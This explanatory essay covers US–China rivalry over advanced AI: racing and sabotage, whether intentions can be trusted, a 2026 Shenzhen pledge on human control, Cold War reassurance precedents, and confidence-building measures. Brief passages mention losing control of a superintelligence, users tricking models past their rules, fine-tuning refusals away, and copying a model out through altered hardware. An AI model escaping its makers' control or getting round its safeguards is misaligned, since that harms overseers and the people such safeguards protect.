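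Some ways of hedging would worry A more than others. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, the political scientist Karl Mueller lists ways for a state to avert an attack on its AI programme. The protective ones include strengthening or hiding its facilities. Strengthening them threatens nobody, but a rival's inspectors would be looking for hidden data centres.

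Matching the rival is the most familiar response and probably the hardest to stop. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know their most advanced systems are unsafe, but each fears losing the race more. Each could then release an unfinished system to beat the other.

Conditional cooperation can start with steps that require little trust. The Indian Express opinion article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* calls incident management the most feasible step, including quick ways to clarify where an AI-enabled cyberattack came from. It also suggests common methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities. If China failed to report an incident, the United States would learn something about China without having given up any weapon.

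Governments may prefer to start with something even easier, such as agriculture. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, suggested in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that quick results on farm trade could build trust. Such results might improve the mood, but a kept promise about soybeans is weak evidence about a secret AI programme.

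Sabotage looks less risky than open war, partly because the attacker may hope to escape blame. Mueller notes that covert attacks weaken deterrence, since a state can't easily threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify. If A's training run failed for no clear reason, A might blame B for a software fault, or blame the wrong country for an attack.

### Whether anyone can know a rival's intentions well enough

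A threshold is useless to B if nothing A does could bring B's doubt below it. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers can rarely be confident of each other's intentions. Intentions are in the minds of a few leaders, who have reasons to hide or misstate them. Outsiders must rely on indirect evidence, such as a state's ideology, type of government or weapons, and Rosato thinks peaceful and hostile states can look alike in all of these. Even good evidence about present intentions goes out of date, which is the type shift problem.

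Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, who debated Rosato in the journal *International Security*, are more hopeful. Glaser argues that a state seeking only security can show this by choosing weapons suited to defence, or by accepting limits that a greedy state would refuse. In Kydd's model, rivals can build trust through concessions that are large enough that a hostile state would not make them, but small enough that a peaceful state can risk them before it trusts its rival.

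Kydd and Rosato also disagree about how the Cold War ended. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. Kydd thinks concessions like these changed Western minds because an untrustworthy state would have hesitated to make them. Rosato thinks American leaders remained uncertain about Soviet intentions, and the new president, George H. W. Bush, did pause talks with Moscow in early 1989 while his officials reviewed policy.

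Both accounts could be true, because much of the dispute is about how confident a state has to be. Rosato asks whether leaders can be close to certain, but B needs to be only 80% sure that A is peaceful. The American government could likewise be unsure of Gorbachev's intentions and still think cooperating was the better choice. Rosato's argument gets stronger as the stakes rise. If domination would be 100 times as bad for B as a war, B would have to be 99% sure, and almost no evidence would be good enough.

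Glaser's and Kydd's arguments are harder to apply to AI than to missiles. Choosing a dual-use model reveals little about a state's aims. A state that expects to dominate its rivals could also make larger concessions than a peaceful one, unless a concession reduced its ability to dominate them.

### Deterrence, restraint and the chance of war

Dan Hendrycks's view is closer to Rosato's. Patell and Guest quote an essay in which he and Adam Khoja write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed deterrence by sabotage, which is meant to work without that trust because B only has to know how close A is to superintelligence.

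But progress is also hard to judge from outside. If B misjudges it, B could sabotage a peaceful programme and give A a reason to become hostile. Patell and Guest also object that Hendrycks and Khoja did not consider whether a state could earn trust by showing restraint.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify racing are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, then a state that races gives its rivals a strong reason to attack before it finishes. It could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't find out about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. A system able to defeat other armies could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people controlling it could use it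 to overpower their own government.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would rather hold back together than race. They call this a trust dilemma, because a state would race only if it expected its rival to race. They illustrate it with the following payoffs, shown here for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

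If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 1 + q. Holding back is therefore better when q is above one ninth, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman do not calculate this figure, but it illustrates their claim that "far from perfect" verification could be good enough.

The result depends heavily on the payoff for holding back alone and losing the race. Here it is 0, only slightly worse than the 1 a state gets when both sides race. If it were −20, a state would need to be about 72% sure that its rival would also hold back. A government that fears domination far more than an accident will therefore reasonably demand much better verification.

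Katzke and Futerman themselves describe such a case. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, but a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build one with equally bad results. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. It would hold back if it thought the risk from China was below 10%, so even in this example the decision depends on how much it believes China.

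Other researchers doubt that any of this will lead to war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme, as thinking preventive conflict is likely, and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the other. Burdette and colleagues titled their 2025 article *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a government might not attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres over work that looks harmless. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, says Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat to humanity. Chinese companies are short of computing power,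 so they think AI is a long way from improving itself beyond human control.

In his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would let a state reliably disarm a nuclear rival. He argues that nobody could test such an attack realistically in advance, and that the defender could use decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its nuclear forces were about to become useless might still strike first.

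Rendall and colleagues accept that the danger could grow. A government might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if it had clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

These researchers disagree more about whether dominance is possible and how bad a war would be than about whether Washington or Beijing is sincere. Suppose a Chinese planner thinks the United States has a 30% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and a 50% chance of abusing that advantage, which makes the chance of domination 15%. If war with the United States would be half as bad as domination, attacking would make sense only if the chance of domination were above 50%, so an attack is clearly a mistake. The planner could be much more suspicious than this and still have no good reason to attack,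 but would have good reason to hedge and to test what the Americans will agree to.

### Grading the Shenzhen pledge

The pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions, which Bessent announced after Shenzhen, is a test of what the United States and China will agree to. Observers can judge it by its wording, what the two states give up by making it, their records, and how easily outsiders could check it. The 2024 Lima pledge on nuclear weapons is a useful comparison.

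| Test | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 | What would raise the Shenzhen grade | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Good | Poor | The same sentence in both governments' accounts | A denial from Beijing, or American officials narrowing it to the launch of an operation |
| Cost | Poor | Poor | A law or published military order, or withdrawal of a weapon that breaks the rule | New weapons designed to attack people without approval |
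| Record | Fair | Fair | Prompt and accurate reports through the incident channel | Proof that either state broke the nuclear pledge |
| Checkability | Poor | Very poor | Tamper-proof records of who approved each strike | Refusal even to discuss how to check it |

The Lima pledge gets its grade for wording because the Chinese summary echoed the American text (Asia Financial, *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*). It was also China's first such statement, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024).

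There is no comparable text from Shenzhen, though Trump's remarks slightly support Bessent's account. He announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Neither phrase covers who must approve an attack. The White House did not respond when Frudd's newspaper, The Epoch Times, asked for more details about the agreement.

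Neither government is known to have given up a weapon, a programme or any money to make the pledge. Bessent said the pledge had "nothing to do with competition". On 30 September, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The new command would not break the pledge if officers approved its attacks, but a state that meant to ignore the pledge would also want such a command.

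Congress could make the American promise harder to break by writing it into law. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026, one of them meant to preserve human accountability in military AI, but neither had passed when Frudd reported on them. A law would bind Trump's successors until Congress changed it, which would also reduce the worry about type shift.

The record earns a middling grade because the evidence is mixed. There is no public sign that either country has broken the nuclear pledge, but Xi's assurance about the South China Sea islands counts against China, and the agreements the United States has left count against it. Xi has called for human control consistently since 2023. Trump's interest in limits is newer and may not last, since he said before their September meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down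 AI?* reported.

Checkability is the worst of the four, because outsiders can rarely tell how much a weapon decides on its own. They might learn of a breach only after a war has begun, from captured equipment or leaked records. The nuclear pledge is also hard to check, but both governments have strong reasons to keep it anyway.

A judge should not average these grades, since good wording would not make up for the lack of any way to check a promise. As it stands, the Shenzhen pledge should hardly change either country's estimate of the other's intentions. Military planners in both countries should prepare as if the pledge did not exist, while diplomats should treat it as a chance to seek conditional cooperation.

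If Trump and Xi publish one agreed sentence at the G20 in Miami, the grade for wording will rise but the other three grades won't change. A published order from each leader to his own armed forces would be worth more, because officers would have a rule to follow and anyone who found evidence of a breach could compare it with the text.

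## Make a promise that a rival can believe

A government can make a sincere promise and still fail to convince its rival. In October 1986, at a summit in Reykjavik, Iceland, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously. Over the next three years, Gorbachev persuaded much of the West that his intentions were peaceful.

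### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and then use its defences to stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. Reagan first offered to share the technology in Geneva in 1985, but Gorbachev did not find the offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum.

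In Reykjavik, Reagan proposed to put the promise in a treaty. Both countries would eliminate their offensive ballistic missiles, and the United States would share the benefits of its missile defences. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him assuring Gorbachev that the United States was not developing the defences to attack. Reagan also appealed to America's record when it alone had nuclear weapons: "We could have dictated to the whole world, but we didn't."

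Gorbachev answered that the United States would not even sell his country oil drilling equipment or milk factories, so sharing its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev replied that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, describe the offer as apparently sincere. But the United States would have had to keep its promise only once the defences worked, when it would have had least to fear from breaking it. Reagan had to leave office in January 1989, and Savranskaya and Blanton think the American military and foreign policy establishment would probably have fought the plan fiercely. The Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told American negotiators that their proposals required "an exceptional level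 of trust".

The two sides also disagreed about testing, so disbelief was not the only obstacle. Under the last American offer, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, both countries would have stayed for ten years in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and continued the testing it permitted. Gorbachev wanted to confine testing to laboratories.

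Savranskaya and Blanton suggest that Gorbachev could have accepted the offer and put Washington under pressure to deliver. Reagan could also have started smaller, by approving the sale of some milk factories. That would have taken away Gorbachev's best example and given him some evidence that an American president could get technology released to the Soviet Union.

### How Gorbachev reassured the West

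Gorbachev had a similar problem, because Western governments had heard peaceful declarations from Moscow for decades. He told Reagan in Reykjavik that the Soviet side would want verification three times more than the Americans did. The table shows what he did before and after that promise, and what a Soviet government secretly planning to attack would have lost by taking each step.

| Date | Soviet step | What a hostile government would have lost |
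|---|---|---|
| August 1985 | Stopped nuclear tests while the United States continued | Little, since it could resume at any time, and did in 1987 |
| September 1986 | Accepted inspections of its military exercises in Europe | Some of the secrecy it needed to prepare an attack |
| December 1987 | Agreed to destroy its intermediate-range missiles | A whole class of missiles that threatened Europe |
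| December 1988 | Announced large troop cuts | Many of the forces it needed for a surprise attack |
| 1989 | Let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall | Its forward positions in Europe |

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the missile treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker call it a decisive step towards ending the Cold War. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. American inspectors kept a permanent watch outside a Soviet factory in Votkinsk that still made a permitted missile with a first stage much like that of a banned one. They checked the containers that left the factory, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

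When Gorbachev announced his troop cuts at the United Nations a year later, he said he would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. An army would have needed those units to invade West Germany but would have had little use for them in defending East Germany.

Kydd's explanation of why this worked depends on how much risk each kind of state will accept. Suppose a concession is equally likely to lead to lasting cooperation or to be exploited by the rival. Lasting cooperation is worth 30 to a peaceful state but only 8 to a hostile one, which would rather take territory. At even odds, a state will make the concession if it could gain more than it could lose. Both kinds of state would risk losing 5, so a concession that small doesn't help the rival tell them apart. Neither would risk losing 40. Only a peaceful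 state would risk losing 15, so a concession of that size is evidence that the state is peaceful.

This reasoning fails if a hostile state gains more than a peaceful one from calming its rival, as in Patell and Guest's game about AI. Gorbachev's cuts avoided this problem because they removed weapons that an attack would have needed, which made Western governments safer whether or not they had judged him correctly.

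Soviet weakness is the main rival explanation. The economy was stagnating and the armed forces consumed a large share of it, so Gorbachev might have made the cuts whatever he thought of the West. Some American officials suspected that he only wanted time to recover. Western leaders may also have relaxed because the Soviet Union was becoming less able to attack. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, argues instead that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of growing trust.

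Soviet weakness explains why Gorbachev wanted to save money better than it explains why he gave up river-crossing units and let inspectors watch a missile factory. Those concessions don't fully explain why his rivals came to trust him either, since the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had declared the Cold War over a few weeks before he announced the troop cuts. The United States, by contrast, is ahead in AI, so it has less reason than Gorbachev had to give anything up, and its rivals have more reason to fear what it might do later.

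### Osgood's small steps

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to start reducing tension when neither trusts the other enough for a treaty. One state announces this aim, then makes a series of small concessions. It says in advance what each concession will be and when it will happen, carries it out on schedule, and invites the rival to reciprocate but doesn't require it to. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger.

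Osgood wanted the state to always keep enough weapons to retaliate. If the rival took advantage of one step, the state would respond just strongly enough to undo the rival's gain and then resume the series of steps.

President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless another country did. The Soviet press printed his speech in full. The two governments agreed on a hotline that month and signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests in August. But the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both of them the year before, so Kennedy's announcement may deserve only part of the credit.

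Small steps are safe largely because even a hostile state could take them without giving up much. Suppose 90% of peaceful states and 80% of hostile ones would take each step. A judge who started at even odds would need to see 19 independent steps to become 90% sure that the state was peaceful. Handing over the list of software weaknesses and opening the laboratory provided the same level of confidence in two steps.

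The rival may also accept a concession and do nothing in return. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for about 18 months while the United States continued. A government using Osgood's method on AI should therefore begin with steps it would not regret if the rival ignored them, such as publishing reports of its own accidents. It can then move on to steps a hostile state would find harder to take.

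### What a government could do about AI

The table lists nine measures, roughly from the weakest to the strongest. The strongest are also the furthest from existing.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it could show or change |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained diplomacy | Exists, but irregular | Whether officials' stated aims stay the same |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September, with no public sign that it is working | Whether a government reports embarrassing accidents |
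| Published doctrine and testing | Exists in part | What the armed forces' own rules allow |
| Legal limits on use | General laws exist, limits for AI are proposals | How many people must agree to an attack |
| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications | Companies publish specifications, but no two governments have agreed on such a clause | What a model is meant to refuse |
| Hardware that limits capability | Research | What a country's chips can be used for |
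| Assets in escrow | Speculative | What the state would lose by attacking |
| Weapons that fire only in defence | Speculative | Whether the state is able to attack first |
| Automatic penalties | Speculative for AI | What an attack would cost, whatever other states decide |

A state can say most things in diplomacy without meaning them, but Patell and Guest think that a rival learns a little from hearing the same priorities year after year. Through regular talks, a state can also learn whether its rival believes its other promises, and new officials can renew what their predecessors said. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the easiest place to start is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. But talks tend to stop when relations worsen, as in July 2024, when China suspended its arms control talks with the United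 States over American arms sales to Taiwan.

An incident channel can prevent a rival from misreading a particular action. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying. But a channel only works if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

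Governments can also publish the rules their armed forces follow and the tests a system must pass before they use it. CSET, the centre where Bresnick works, counts public commitments to test AI among the ways a government can bind itself. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, requires the weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase open to wide interpretation. Rivals would learn more from a stricter version, though officials could still make secret exceptions. Patell and Guest warn that a sudden revision might also lead rivals to think the United States had invented something new, and so speed up the race.

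Legal limits would force a president to involve more people before attacking. American law requires presidents to report military action to Congress within 48 hours and end it within 60 days unless Congress approves, but in 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities" under that law. Patell and Guest suggest requiring consultation before any use of force against a foreign state. Congress would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to an AI attack that lasted a few hours and involved no soldiers. Covert operations would need their own rule, since a president can delay telling Congress about them.

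A model specification sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into it, so that the model would refuse to help attack them. The government could add a public process for changing the text and an audit whenever anyone removed the clause. Rivals could test the public version. But users can often trick models into breaking their rules, and anyone with the weights can cheaply train the refusal away. The clause would also be hard to draft, because a model that refused every operation on foreign networks could not help stop an attack routed through a foreign server.

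Limits built into hardware could be harder to get around. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a separate processor that is sealed in a tamper-resistant case with each AI chip and lets the chip run only within agreed rules. Two rival blocs could each build one of these processors and put both in every device. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed, so neither bloc would have to trust the other's work.

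Inspectors would still have to watch production. If they took apart one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching an attacker who had slipped in 1,000 altered devices, but only about a 1% chance if the attacker had slipped in ten. Aarne and Petrie think a single altered device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system. States would also have to account for ordinary AI chips made without the second processor. Even if every device worked, a model that could not design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that helped people design them.

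Patell and Guest call the last three measures speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. With escrow, a country hands valuable property to a third party and loses it if it breaks its promise. The United States could keep some of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

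The property has to stay abroad for as long as the promise matters, or the owner can wait to get it back and then attack. The deposit also has to stay large enough to matter after AI has made the owner much richer. Patell and Guest suggest adding to it as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. A dominant state might take its property back by force, though it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

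In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in defence. Such a weapon would stay locked until its sensors detected an attack. Its owner would want to be able to set off the sensors without an attack, and an enemy would want to hide a real attack from them. A missile that switches itself off when it enters foreign airspace is easier to design, because it only has to detect its own location. But even a purely defensive weapon can help an attacker who has other weapons, which was the Soviet complaint about Reagan's missile defences. To reassure rivals, active shields would therefore have to make up much of the state's arsenal, and rivals would need to know that it was not building replacements without locks.

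An automatic penalty might cut the power to a country's military data centres if sensors detected that it had struck first. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which let any participant start a process that would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it. Britain, France and Germany started that process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A power switch would not need other governments to cooperate. However, an enemy could set it off with faked evidence, and its owner could build new data centres without a switch.

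Patell and Guest don't expect any single measure to be enough, but think that several together might be. The measures have to make up for each other's weaknesses. Talks, a published doctrine and a model specification could all fail at once if a new president changed his mind, but chips held abroad would still be there.

### Evidence that assurances can work

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested what makes people believe a powerful state's promise to hold back. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise China's claim to islands administered by Japan. China threatened to put pressure on American forces if the United States refused, and promised peaceful relations if it agreed.

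The researchers randomly varied two facts in what people read. One was whether China was militarily stronger or weaker than the United States in the region. The other was whether China had kept a 2020 agreement dividing other islands with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam for more.

| What people read | Belief in China's promise (0 to 4) | Belief in China's threat (0 to 4) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
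|---|---|---|---|
| China was stronger, compared with weaker | −0.21 | +0.45 | −0.20 |
| China had kept its earlier agreement, compared with pressing for more | +0.35 | −0.07, which could be chance | −0.25 |

Strength made China's threat more believable and its promise less so. A record of restraint made the promise more believable without noticeably weakening the threat, and made people about 13% less willing to resist. The effects were modest. Even when China had kept its earlier agreement, average belief in its promise was only about 2, the middle of the scale. But people had read about just one agreement, and a longer record might do more.

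Before giving up his nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi sought assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States and its allies bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. Western governments said they were protecting civilians, but another ruler offered the same bargain would have good reason to hesitate. Such a promise is attached to a demand, unlike a general declaration that AI is for peaceful purposes, but both depend on whether a strong state will hold back when it could take more.

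Public opinion may also help to hold leaders to their promises. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. Cebul and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Levy and others, which found that leaders suffer politically for entering a conflict they had publicly promised to stay out of. Neither finding removes the earlier doubt about whether voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise if doing so had made their country dominant.

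### Objections to reassuring a rival

Many American officials would object that the United States should not give up an advantage to please an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the main benefit goes to the United States, which would suffer badly in a war even if it won. They point out that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War to keep the balance stable rather than to win.

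The reply weakens as the danger of war falls. If a war would do a state 20 times as much harm as a measure to prevent it, the measure is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of war by more than five percentage points. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* presents a model in which assurances are necessary only when war would follow without them. Researchers who think that nobody will start a war over AI can therefore reasonably oppose putting chips in escrow while supporting an incident channel, which burdens a state less.

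Reassurance may also invite coercion, because a rival that learns that fear wins concessions can claim to be afraid of everything. The earlier evidence that countries face more challenges after backing down supports this worry, but those countries had yielded in a dispute. In the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, China held back after making a deal, and its threats stayed about as believable as before. A government should therefore offer reassurance before a rival threatens it, and say in advance what it will not discuss. Patell and Guest would limit such commitments to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, but they don't say how to stop a rival from asking for more.

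Reassuring a rival can also reveal secrets. CSET acknowledges this tension between transparency and security, and advises governments to consider how to reveal a capability as well as whether to. One way to limit the damage is to restrict what inspectors see, as at Votkinsk, where they could check what left the factory without seeing how it made its missiles. Inspectors can't measure an AI model as it leaves a data centre, so governments would have to rely on the less mature methods for checking computing without seeing the data. Until those methods improve, governments can share accident reports and numbers of chips much more safely than models.

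### If China makes the promise

Patell and Guest wrote about the United States and left open how other countries would have to adapt their measures. Laws would do less to make China's promises believable. Its legislature does not block its leaders' decisions, and Xi commands the armed forces, so an American would learn little from a Chinese law requiring consultation before an attack. Voters cannot punish Xi for breaking his word, and some Chinese nationalists might be angrier if he kept a promise to hold back than if he broke it.

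Penalties that foreigners control would be more convincing. Beijing wants other countries to adopt Chinese models, and those customers could leave if China used the models to spy on or attack them. Putting chips in escrow would be a bigger sacrifice for China than for the United States, because Chinese companies are short of advanced chips. They would also have to use the escrowed chips over the internet. The American rule of November 2026 restricts this for some hardware, so Washington might have to grant an exception first.

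Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it had a small arsenal and was thought to store most warheads apart from their missiles, which made the promise easier to believe. American officials have become more doubtful as the arsenal has grown. A Chinese promise about military AI would likewise be more convincing if China's forces looked unsuited to a surprise attack.

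China may find it easier to reassure others while it is behind, since people in the experiment believed its promise more when it was the weaker side. But Taiwan would complicate any promise to respect sovereignty, because Beijing regards the island as its own territory and could say that an attack there broke no promise. A pledge not to use AI against hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems anywhere would cover Taiwan's hospitals and grid without either government having to say whose territory they are in.
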